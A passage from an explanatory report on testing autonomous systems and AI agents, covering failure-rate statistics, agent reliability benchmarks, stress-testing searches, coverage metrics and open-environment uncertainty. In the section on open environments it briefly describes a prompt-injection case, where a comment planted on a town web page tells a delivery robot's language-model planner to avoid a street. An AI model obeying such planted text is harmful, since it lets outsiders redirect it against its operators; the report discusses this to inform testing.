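For extremely rare failures, this reduction in testing doesn't help much. With a target of one failure per billion hours, and 90% prior confidence that the rate is ten times lower than that, the assessor needs 830 million hours of testing, or about 95,000 years. At 95% prior confidence, the formula requires no tests because the other evidence is already sufficient. The method is useful mainly because assessors must state how much of their confidence comes from evidence other than testing, so that others can challenge it. It only partly addresses the problem of the fog, since the formula still assumes that the n trips resemble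 real use.

### When a thousand runs count as 95

Repeating the same tests seems a cheap way to get more of them. Suppose a tester gives a software agent 50 tasks and runs each one 20 times. If the agent fails a task once, it will probably fail it again, so the thousand results are not independent. Statisticians measure this with the within-task correlation ρ, which is 0 if repeated runs of a task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task has the same result. For k tasks with m runs each, the effective sample size is

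km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95. If the agent succeeds in 90% of the runs, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, but ignoring the correlation would give 1 point. Repeating the same 50 tasks more times would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 50 / 0.5 = 100 even with unlimited runs. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would give an effective sample size of 1,000.

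Counting repeated runs as independent can make a clean record look stronger than it is. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if those runs are 50 scenarios repeated 20 times each, and the repeats always agree, the tester has only 50 independent results and can claim only that the rate is below about 6%.

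Field records have a similar weakness, because all the cars in a fleet may share a software fault and their crashes can come in clusters. Pan and colleagues recommend widening the intervals when the counts vary more than independent events would. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be large after such a correction. Even if the variance were four times as large as for independent crashes, the interval would widen only from 79–85% to about 77–87%.

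Repeated runs do work well for measuring how much an agent's behaviour varies on the same task. Richard and colleagues include measured run-to-run variation among the narrow claims about an agent that testers could support with mature methods, even when they can't support a broad claim about the whole system.

### Two agents that succeed half the time

Suppose two agents process airline refunds, and each gets half its cases right. The steady agent always gets the same half right, while the erratic agent has a 50% chance on every case. If each handles a randomly chosen case five times, the steady agent has a 50% chance of succeeding all five times, and the erratic one has about a 3% chance. A company could give the steady agent only the cases it can do, but couldn't predict which cases the erratic one would get right.

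Rabanser and colleagues express the difference as *outcome consistency*. If p̂ₜ is the share of successful runs on task t, and there are T tasks, the score is

C = (1/T) × [(2p̂₁ − 1)² + … + (2p̂_T − 1)²].

The steady agent scores 1, because its p̂ₜ is always either 1 or 0, which makes every term 1. The erratic agent's p̂ₜ is 0.5 in the long run, so it scores 0. In a short experiment, however, its score will be too high. With five runs per task, its p̂ₜ can never be exactly 0.5, and its score averages 0.2.

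Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues group into four dimensions. *Consistency* also covers whether repeated runs take similar steps and use similar resources. *Robustness* is the share of an agent's accuracy that survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. *Predictability* is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. *Safety* is 1 minus the product of two numbers, the probability that the agent breaks a stated rule and the average severity when it does.

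The overall score averages the first three scores and leaves out safety, because an average can hide a rare disaster. The safety score can hide one too. It weights violations by severity, from 0.25 to 1, so an agent that commits the worst kind in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, higher than the 0.98 for an agent that commits a moderate violation (0.5) in 4% of tasks.

### Does reliability lag behind capability?

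Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web browsing and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk. Each agent did every task five times, and also did the tasks with reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberate tool faults.

Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low in every model. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Most handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded.

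Recent models broke fewer rules than earlier ones, and their average confidence was closer to their real success rate. But on GAIA, their confidence on individual tasks was no better a guide to which ones they had failed, and for some of the newest models it was worse. A user of such a model could estimate how many answers were wrong but would not know which ones to check.

One objection is that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree for a model that never fails, but reply that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks. The formula for outcome consistency supports both positions. An agent with an average success rate of 95% can't score below (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81, however its failures are distributed. At 50%, it can score anything from 0 to 1, so its consistency can't be inferred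 from its accuracy.

The formula also complicates the claim of a lag. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent and scores 1. If it improves until it succeeds half the time on each task, its score falls to 0, although no user would prefer the earlier version. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Other features of the overall score could also hide progress. Handling tool faults and changed formats makes up more than a fifth of it, and most models were already near the maximum on both. Another fifth depends on how similar an agent's steps and costs are across runs, so an agent that finds a different good route each time loses points.

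The low outcome consistency and the failure to flag wrong answers on GAIA don't depend on how the overall score is put together, so they are stronger evidence than the trend. These two results may not hold for later models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which Nakayashiki tested. Each benchmark also used only one way of turning a model into an agent, and a language model judged the safety violations.

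The airline tasks are also few. With a within-task correlation of 0.5, five runs of 26 tasks are about as informative as 43 independent runs, so the standard error is 6 percentage points for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. Comparing models on identical tasks removes some of that noise, but a small difference between two models on τ-bench could still easily be due to chance.

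## How do testers search for the situations an agent handles badly?

If a tester sends the delivery robot on 3,000 ordinary trips, nearly all of them will involve only situations it handles well. If the robot makes a dangerous decision once in 10,000 trips, it will probably complete all 3,000 without one, and the maker won't learn what to repair. Sparrow and colleagues therefore saw efficient search for problem areas as one key to testing autonomous systems, although they warned that it might not be enough. Most searches run in simulation, where a program can try a situation, change it based on the result and try again thousands of times.

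Some testers want to find failures they can repair, and others want to know how often failures occur. A set of tests that is excellent for one purpose can be nearly useless for the other.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Suppose the robot works in a town where fog occurs on one trip in 1,000. It makes a dangerous decision on a tenth of its foggy trips and never on clear ones, so its failure rate r is 1 in 10,000. A tester who knows how common fog is, but not how the robot copes with it, wants to estimate r to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence. With ordinary trips, this takes

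n = 1.96² × (1 − r) / (0.1² × r) ≈ 3.8 million simulations.

If the tester simulates only foggy trips, about one in ten fails. Only one trip in 1,000 is foggy, so the tester divides the measured rate by 1,000 to get the failure rate across all trips. Because the tester now measures a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.0001, the same formula gives about 3,500 simulations.

This is a simple case of *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the tests. Let f(x) be 1 if the agent fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate in use is the sum over all situations

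Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over tests drawn from q, in which each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The tester therefore draws n situations from q, adds the weights of the failures and divides by n. In the fog example every weight is 0.001.

The saving shrinks if the weights vary. Let Q be the share of tests that fail, and v the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. The tester then needs about 384 × [(1 + v)/Q − 1] tests. If half the failures had a weight of 0.0019 and half 0.0001, v would be 0.81 and the tester would need about 6,600 tests.

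A more serious problem arises if q leaves out situations in which the agent fails. Suppose the robot also makes a dangerous decision on one in 10,000 clear trips. Its true failure rate is then about 2 in 10,000, but a tester who simulates only fog will report 1 in 10,000, however many simulations they run. Making 1% of the simulations clear trips hardly helps. Of 3,500 simulations, 35 would be clear trips, and the chance that any of them included a failure would be only 0.35%. If one did, that failure would have a weight of about 100 and would push the estimate to nearly 3%. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but almost every tester would report about half the true rate.

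The ideal q would sample only failures, each in proportion to its probability in use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, and a single test would be enough to measure it. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing all the failures, so in practice testers use earlier runs to estimate where the failures are.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this for traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. They trained simulated drivers to make rare, dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test, using only the safety-critical moments of the training data. Weighting the results let them estimate crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. They also tested a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic.

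### Training an opponent

*Adaptive stress testing* also uses a second learner, but to search for the most likely way the agent could fail. Lee used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) to test a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. Later projects applied it to driverless cars, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applied it to ships.

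*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the procedure as a loop. At each step of a simulation, the learner chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading. The simulator applies it and lets the tested agent respond. It then shows the learner how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The tester needs no access to the agent's internals.

The probability of a sequence of disturbances is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so testers can reward the learner with the logarithm of each step's probability, and the most likely sequence will have the highest total. Suppose one collision requires three sensor errors, each with a probability of 0.1. Its score is 3 × ln 0.1 ≈ −6.9. Another requires one error with a probability of 0.001 and two readings with a probability of 0.9 each,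 for a score of about −7.1. The first collision is slightly more likely, so it gets the higher score.

Three ordinary readings without a collision would score −0.3, so the learner also needs a penalty for runs in which nothing goes wrong. A penalty of 5 would be too small here, because the total of −5.3 is still higher than the −6.9 for a collision, and the learner would score best by never causing one. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) describe this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. Testers often avoid it by reducing the penalty when the vehicle comes close to a collision, but "close" can be hard to define for other kinds of failure. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used an algorithm that stores the states it has reached and explores onwards from them. It found collisions with a simulated pedestrian in scenarios where other learners found none.

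Researchers had demonstrated such searches almost entirely on simple academic driving programs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried two of them on the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while the search adds errors to the position the truck perceives. A standard academic driver model crashed in 40.1% of plain simulations with random errors, while the commercial software never crashed.

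| Method | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Both searches had 1,000 training runs before the 300 runs in the table. The diffusion method generates sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle, trains on those, and then generates more.

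The 94.6% measures how well the search works, not how often the truck would crash. The 2,000 runs without a crash indicate that, with errors of this kind, the truck crashes in fewer than 0.15% of such manoeuvres. Adaptive stress testing also did poorly at its original aim of finding likely failures. Its error sequences had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion method, so they were far less likely. Warner and colleagues also found that adaptive stress testing tends to produce variations on a single pattern. When they moved the other vehicle's cut-in point by five metres either way, that pattern still led to a collision in all 200 runs.

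### Where a small change flips the outcome

Testers can also look for the edge of the region where an agent behaves well. Suppose an underwater vehicle passes through wide gaps between obstacles and turns back at narrow ones. A tester could find the width at which its behaviour changes by starting in the middle of the range from 0 to 10 metres and repeatedly halving the remaining interval. This takes ten tests to get within a centimetre, compared with 1,000 for trying the whole range in one-centimetre steps.

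Halving works when only one factor varies and the outcome changes only once. With many factors, the boundary between outcomes is a surface of unknown shape, and there may be several such boundaries. To find them, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), developed by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, first builds a statistical model of the runs so far and chooses new tests where the model predicts very mixed results and few earlier tests exist. It then groups the results by outcome and gives the tester pairs of neighbouring scenarios that ended differently.

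*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) gives an example of such a pair. With an obstacle at position 0.80 on the map, the vehicle hit it. With the obstacle at 0.79, the vehicle avoided it and then abandoned the mission because it estimated that it lacked the fuel for the longer route. Only the obstacle's position differs between the two runs, which makes the cause much easier to find. The pair also raises the question of whether the vehicle was right to turn back, which testers would miss if they searched only for collisions.

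RAPT was originally designed for scenarios that always have the same result. Real underwater vehicles drift off course, so Mullins and colleagues added currents and navigation errors and ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In one scenario, the vehicle completed its mission safely in the first run, stayed safe but missed part of the mission in the second, and completed the mission unsafely in the third. The boundary between outcomes had become a band in which either could occur. In artificial test problems, the search still found narrow bands more efficiently than evenly spaced tests did. When the band covered almost the whole space, the search had no boundary to concentrate on and spread its tests evenly.

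A boundary can also lie in conditions that the agent will almost never meet. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) recommends prioritizing failures in scenes that resemble recent or common operation, because those are more likely to recur after deployment. RAPT's pairs are good candidates for expensive field tests, but the tester still has to decide which ones are realistic.

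### A thousand copies of the same crash

*Fuzzing* is an older technique in which a program makes random changes to inputs, keeps the promising ones and changes them again. In 2022, Pang and colleagues adapted it to learned policies with a tool called MDPFuzz, which changes the starting situation and favours changes that greatly affect the policy's reward or lead to unfamiliar sequences of states.

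Testers can easily find more crashes by repeatedly altering a situation that already causes one, but the crashes may all have the same cause. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore searched for failures that differ from each other. One of their methods, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into a grid. For a simulated lunar lander, the axes are where the craft first touches the ground and how fast it is descending. Each of the 2,500 cells keeps only the worst run with that behaviour, and the program creates new tests by altering these runs. Their other method, novelty search, looks only for unfamiliar behaviour, regardless of how badly the policy does.

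Each method had 5,000 tests per problem. The table shows how many more or fewer distinct failure-causing situations it found than random testing.

| Method | Two-legged walker | Lunar lander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | +17% | about the same | −27% |
| MAP-Elites | +30% | up to +206% | up to +12% |
| Novelty search | +56% | up to +152% | −23% |

In the lander problem, MAP-Elites also found 189% more kinds of faulty behaviour than random testing. It had no such advantage in the other two problems, so finding more failures did not always mean finding more varied ones. The result depends on the tester's choice of axes. The lander's grid records the first contact with the ground, but landers that touch down in different places can slide into the same ridge. The final positions of the failed landers were up to 30% less spread out than in random testing.

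*Gimitest* compared three searches on a lander policy, varying only the initial push on the craft. An evolutionary search and a simplified version of MDPFuzz each found tight clusters of failures. Random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the craft started with a push down and to the right. A guided search can focus so heavily on the first weaknesses it finds that it reveals little about the others, so it makes sense to reserve some tests for random sampling.

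### Testing where the choice matters

In many situations an agent could do almost anything without harm. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) saves tests by skipping these situations. It defines the importance of a state as the difference between the chance of staying safe after the best action and after the worst, assuming that the agent makes the best possible choices afterwards. Suppose the delivery robot is beside a canal. If it turns away, it can certainly stay safe, but if it moves forward, it has only a 60% chance even with perfect choices afterwards. The importance of this state is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. In an empty square, every move leaves the chance at 1, so the importance is 0.

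The method requires a model of the environment, which a program uses to calculate two probabilities of staying safe from each state, one assuming the best choices in all untested states and the other assuming the worst. The program then checks what the policy does in the most important states, deletes the other actions in those states from the model, and recalculates both probabilities. A state is safe if even the lower probability meets the safety target, and a failure if even the higher one misses it.

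Pranger and colleagues tried this on a small world of slippery tiles around a pool of lava. It had 196 states, counting each combination of position and direction separately. After checking the policy's choice in only 33 states, the program had classified all of them, 145 as safe and 51 as failures. When it picked states at random, it had to check almost all of them.

A skiing game with about 2.2 million states had too many important states to test them all. Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group, which reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. The results are less certain, because an untested state may give a different result from the tested ones in its group.

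### Choosing a hundred tasks from five hundred

Developers usually test language-model agents on a fixed collection of tasks, and they have to repeat the tests whenever they change the model, its instructions or its tools. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing a smaller set of tasks, using recorded results from ten collections.

The best method overall for estimating an agent's success rate was to sort the tasks into categories and take one from each category in turn. The categories reflect features such as a task's software project, its length, and whether it includes an error trace. For the agent GPT 5.2 Codex, testing on 100 tasks chosen this way from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, gave an estimate within 0.8 percentage points of the success rate on all 500 and cut the cost from $225 to $47. Across 13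 agents, the median error was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. However, the method isn't reliably better than random selection. On a set of programming-contest problems, its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection.

Testers found more failures by running the tasks that another language model rated hardest than by running tasks at random. For GPT 5.2 Codex, the 100 tasks rated hardest included 53 failures, while a random 100 included about 27. These hard tasks give a poor estimate of the overall success rate, because the agent solves only 47% of them but 73% of the full set.

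The tester can't correct this with weights, because the other 400 tasks had no chance of selection. Simulating only foggy trips has the same problem. A tester who wants both failures and an estimate could instead draw tasks at random, with a higher chance for difficult ones, and weight each result by the inverse of its task's chance of selection. The 100 hardest tasks also cost more to run, with a median of $80 per agent compared with $47 for the 100 chosen by category.

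### Failures that no policy could avoid

A search that rewards failure can succeed by creating situations that no agent could handle. Earlier work on policy bugs excluded these by looking for a plan that did better than the agent's, but many search tools count every failure.

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) generated situations in which policies for four simple video games failed. To check whether the failures were avoidable, they had other strong policies attempt the same situations. The share that at least one policy survived ranged from 38% to about 90%. They suspect that many of the rest were impossible, although similarly trained policies could also share a weakness. They kept only the situations that some policies survived and many failed. The resulting test suites were also harder for 20 policies that were not used in the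 selection, so developers could reuse them for later versions of an agent.

Pranger and colleagues had a model, so they could tell exactly which failures were the policy's fault and which no policy could have avoided. For a drone flying between buildings in fairly strong simulated wind, they found only 15 states where the policy was unsafe but a better one would have been safe. Random testing of the same policy reported 613 failures, so very few of those can have been the policy's fault.

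In the truck experiment, the diffusion method found nine collisions. Warner and colleagues classed four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. This criterion is probably too generous, because the required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, and a more cautious truck might have slowed down well before that.

### Failures of the simulator

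Suppose a simulator wrongly shows a collision in one situation in 1,000, while the agent really fails in one in 10,000. A tester who samples at random will find ten false failures for every real one. Guided search doesn't solve this. The learner gets the same reward for a false collision as for a real one, so it may concentrate on the simulator's mistakes.

A simulator doesn't have to be realistic in every respect. Sparrow and colleagues argue that a crude weather model may be good enough for studying decisions, as long as the simulated sensor data have exactly the format the perception software expects. Cruder models also run faster, which allows more tests.

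Warner and colleagues avoided simulating sensors by adding errors directly to the perceived position of the other vehicle. They assumed a limit that a sensor would have to meet, with a typical error along the road of one metre plus two centimetres for each metre of distance. They did not measure the errors of real sensors. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument covers only position errors, and a search that varies only these would not have found the Uber car's fault of discarding an object's history whenever its label changed.

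The most direct check is to repeat some of the failures with a real vehicle on a closed track. If they recur, the simulator didn't cause them. This check can't reveal failures that the simulator was unable to produce.

### When a search finds nothing

If 2,000 random simulations produce no failures, a tester can put an upper limit on the failure rate under the simulated conditions. Guided simulations don't allow this because they aren't a random sample. A guided search that finds no failures is reassuring only if it would probably have found one that existed, which is hard to know. MDPFuzz did better than random testing on the walker and worse on the taxi, and a tester can't tell in advance which of these a new agent will resemble.

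Testers can estimate how much a search misses by planting faults in a copy of the agent and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 18 of 20, it would probably find most faults of a similar kind, but the result is little evidence about kinds that nobody thought to plant. Pranger and colleagues' method can show that no failures remain, as it did for 145 of the 196 states around the lava, but only for an environment that the tester can model completely.

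## What can testing show when the environment is open?

Pranger and colleagues could classify every state around their pool of lava because nothing new could enter that environment. It isn't possible to list every state of a town. Its council can change the rules for pavements a week after the delivery robot passes its tests, and the results then only describe how the robot behaved under the old rules.

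### Chance, ignorance and surprise

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty, using an imaginary universe with two planets. *Aleatory* uncertainty is chance variation. An astronomer who knows only how often each planet passes through each region can give the odds that a planet will be in a particular region tonight, but not its position. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a gap that the astronomer knows about, such as how a planet's mass is distributed, and that more measurements would narrow. *Ontological* uncertainty is ignorance of something the model leaves out, such as a third planet that nobody suspects until the other two stray from their predicted paths.

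The delivery robot faces all three at the bridge. If it has found the bridge open on 70 of 100 trips, it can estimate the chance at 70%, give or take 9 percentage points. After 10,000 trips the margin is less than one point, so more data have removed most of its ignorance about the chance. The next trip is still just as uncertain, because the bridge is closed about three times in ten. And if the robot's world model has only the values "open" and "closed", no number of trips will prepare it for the week when the council replaces the bridge with a ferry.

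Testers can often work around a known gap without closing it. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. A tester can weigh the car or try both ends of the range, where the same force produces accelerations that differ by about 11%. Testers can't do this for a gap that nobody has noticed. Gansch and Adee expect redundancy, such as sensors with overlapping views, to help little against ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know. They put more faith in watching the system after release, and they also recommend restricting the conditions in which it operates.

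### Four ways in which a system is open

The most obvious way an environment can be open is that new kinds of situation can arise. Suppose the council allows electric scooters on pavements. The robot classifies a rider standing on a scooter as a pedestrian and predicts a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second. The rider is moving at 6 metres per second, so in two seconds the rider travels 12 metres instead of the predicted 3 metres.

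Agents also fetch inputs for themselves. In Richard and colleagues' example, an agent that keeps a picture of nearby ships decides where the picture has gaps and which sensors to query to fill them, so how complete the picture is depends partly on the agent under test. Fetched text causes a further problem, because a language model may treat it as an instruction. If the delivery robot's planner reads the town's roadworks page, a visitor could post a comment there telling delivery robots to avoid the high street. The comment would pass any check on format, type or length, none of which establishes that a text is safe to act on. Testers can at least record the source and time of every input, which helps them separate the effect of the conditions they set from that of what the agent chose to read.

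Developers may add tools and services after testing. For example, a robot that could only read the state of a movable bridge might gain a service for asking the operator to keep the bridge open to traffic. The robot drives as before, but it can now delay boats, which were not included in its tests. A new agent joining a group can have a similar effect. Richard and colleagues note that a certificate for the tested configuration may no longer be valid unless the deployed system restricts and records such additions.

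Finally, the agent itself can change, through learning or simply through memory. Suppose that after three failed deliveries the robot notes that nobody is ever at home in Mill Lane, and from then on leaves that street until last. It is still running the software that passed the tests, but the residents of Mill Lane now get their parcels late.

### Coverage of a declared domain

The most direct response to an open environment is to claim less about where the robot can work. The maker declares an operational design domain, tests the robot inside it and keeps the robot out of all other conditions. This works best where the relevant conditions are easy to list. Richard and colleagues think the approach will transfer poorly from driving to military command, because weather and road types are easier to specify in advance than the conditions of a contested operation.

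Once there is a list, testers can measure how much of it they have covered. In an example from *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), three yes-or-no features of a traffic situation give 2³ = 8 classes, so a set of test drives that contains only one class has a coverage of 12.5%. Twenty such features would give over a million classes, and testers usually settle for something less demanding. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for simulated driving tests, scores a set of tests as

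Cov = α × (w₁C₁ + … + w_kC_k) + (1 − α) × C_pair.

Each C is the share of one factor's possible values that appear in the tests, and the weights w add up to 1. C_pair is the share of pairs of values that appear together, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two measures. Suppose a tester runs the robot once on a dry pavement by day and once on a wet pavement at night. The tests include both surfaces and both kinds of light, so each C is 1, but they include only two of the four pairs, so C_pair is 0.5. With α = 0.5, the tests score 75%, although the robot was never tested on a wet pavement by day.

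Any such score is a share of a list that somebody wrote, so tests could cover the robot's entire list without including a scooter. The recordings from which testers build scenarios can have gaps too, and *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. Driving data may miss part of the declared domain, such as a type of road. Or they may include every type of road but lack important details, such as the paths of some other vehicles, so the data can be incomplete even when coverage is high.

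Covering every condition also doesn't show how often the agent will fail, because some conditions, like the fog in the earlier example, may be rarer in testing than in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, therefore proposes that testers state how common each condition in the declared domain is and how the conditions depend on each other. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can use these to sample tests that represent actual use, as long as the stated frequencies remain accurate.

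### Known and unknown hazards

The car industry has a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, deals with risks that come from an inadequate specification or from a system that doesn't perform well enough. The fatal Uber crash belongs here, since the driving system reported no fault on that trip. The standard divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The delivery robot's might include these:

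| | The robot copes | The robot is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know of it | A pram on a wide pavement | A glass door that its sensors can't detect |
| Developers don't know of it | A carnival procession | A scooter at 6 metres per second |

The aim is to shrink the set of dangerous scenarios that developers don't yet know about. In the process described in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), developers specify the system and its domain, look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and estimate the risk. They test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any step, they modify the system. Otherwise, they evaluate the remaining risk and can release the system.

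That last evaluation is the difficult one. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard calls for evaluating whether the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is small enough and suggests 16 methods for doing so, but does not give the number of such scenarios or their probabilities. In July 2026, ISO's revision of the standard was at the working-draft stage.

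*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises a more basic objection, that finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much if there are very many rare ones. Suppose ten kinds of event each cause a dangerous decision once in 10,000 hours, for a combined rate of once in 1,000 hours. After 30,000 hours of testing, developers have a 95% chance of having met any given kind. If they fix everything they meet, the combined rate should fall to about once in 20,000 hours. Now suppose the same initial rate comes from 1,000 kinds of event, each causing a dangerous decision once in a million hours. After 30,000 hours, the developers will have met and fixed about 30 of them, and the robot will still make a dangerous decision about every 1,030 hours.

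### How much has nobody seen yet?

Testers can estimate which of these worlds they are in. Suppose the robot has logged 10,000 encounters, and 30 kinds of event appear in the log exactly once. The Good–Turing rule puts the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind at

f₁ / n = 30 / 10,000 = 0.3%,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of encounters. To see why, take any encounter out of the log and check whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. It is missing for exactly 30 of the 10,000. An encounter from this town is therefore new, compared with about 10,000 others, roughly 0.3% of the time. The estimate has a margin of error. If another 15 kinds appear exactly twice, the standard error is about √(30 + 2 × 15) / 10,000 ≈ 0.08 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.45%.

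*STADS* (2018) applied the rule to fuzzing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species that an ecologist might discover. If the tests have exposed no error so far, the estimated chance of discovering a new species on the next test is an upper bound on the chance of exposing an error, because an error would count as a new species. This argument is weaker for the robot because it may pass a hundred prams safely and misjudge the next, although another pram is not a new kind of event.

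The rule assumes that encounters are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If scooters arrive tomorrow and make up 5% of encounters, the estimate from tonight's log will still be 0.3%. That estimate applies to rare events in the town as it was when the log was recorded, and it can't be used to predict that the town will change.

What testing can show also depends on how finely the tester divides events. A tester who records every encounter as "an obstacle" will never see a new event, but adding the exact time to each description would make every event new. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) examines recordings from motion sensors worn by people doing everyday activities. One set of recordings contained 14 activities, which became 78 states when the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement were also distinguished. With a still finer division, about 95% of the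 data fell into states with fewer than five examples. The paper reports the same 95% for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis and treats this as a sign that the problem is general. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, since a coarser division would have lowered either figure. These results also come from observed frequencies, which leave out any state that never appeared.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) asked how much data testers need before they have probably seen every kind of scenario. They used a neural network to sort three-second drone recordings of German motorway traffic into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then added one imaginary undiscovered category and simulated how many scenarios it would take to have a 95% chance of seeing every category. If the extra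 category made up 1 in 100,000 scenarios, it took about 300,000 scenarios regardless of the number of categories, which is again three divided by the rate. If it made up 1 in 1,000, it took about 3,900 scenarios with 64 categories and 36,000 with 253, because finer divisions create rarer categories.

These numbers are probably too low for an open road, because the calculation covers only one undiscovered category. If there were 1,000 undiscovered categories, each making up 1 in 100,000 scenarios, testers would need about 990,000 scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing them all. Roßberg and colleagues also balanced their recordings to make staying in lane, moving left and moving right about equally common, so the frequencies in the calculation differ from those in real traffic.

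### Recognising an unfamiliar input

An agent can also check each input as it arrives, using a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The score can be based, for example, on the uncertainty of a neural network's output or on the input's distance from the training examples.

False alarms are a serious problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 0.3% of the robot's encounters are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm for 5% of familiar ones. In 10,000 encounters it will raise about 28 correct alarms and nearly 500 false ones, so only about 5% of its alarms will be correct. A robot that stopped at every alarm would often obstruct the pavement needlessly. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.3%. Raising the detector's threshold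 would reduce false alarms but, as with a Doppler radar, it would also cause more missed detections.

Testers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs, but to measure how many unfamiliar inputs it catches, they have to choose those inputs themselves. Pal and colleagues point out that many benchmarks use curated collections of outliers. Accuracy on such a benchmark is weak evidence about an agent that will mostly meet rare but legitimate conditions, such as a sensor worn at an unusual angle. An agent can raise few alarms and still have very little data on many of the conditions it meets.

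A detector may also miss a change in the world because each input looks normal. A scooter rider looks like a pedestrian to the robot, so the detector raises no alarm, but the robot predicts the wrong speed. Leahy and colleagues observe that neither detectors of unfamiliar inputs nor ordinary runtime monitors are designed to recognise when an agent's model no longer fits its surroundings. Comparing predictions with events would help here. If "pedestrians" keep arriving at four times the predicted speed, the model is wrong.

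### Comparing an agent with its former self

When the agent itself has changed, testers can compare it with the version they tested. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy with the original configuration and memory, and replaying a sample of real inputs through it. Since agents vary from run to run, testers first need to know how often the frozen copy makes different decisions on the same input.

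Suppose two runs of the frozen copy choose different actions on 6% of 200 inputs, while the deployed agent differs from the frozen copy on 15% of another 200. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.03,

so the gap of 0.09 is three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The agent's behaviour has changed, but the comparison doesn't establish whether it has improved. It may have learned that the bridge closes on Sundays, or it may have given up on Mill Lane. Testers still have to judge the choices on which the two versions differ.

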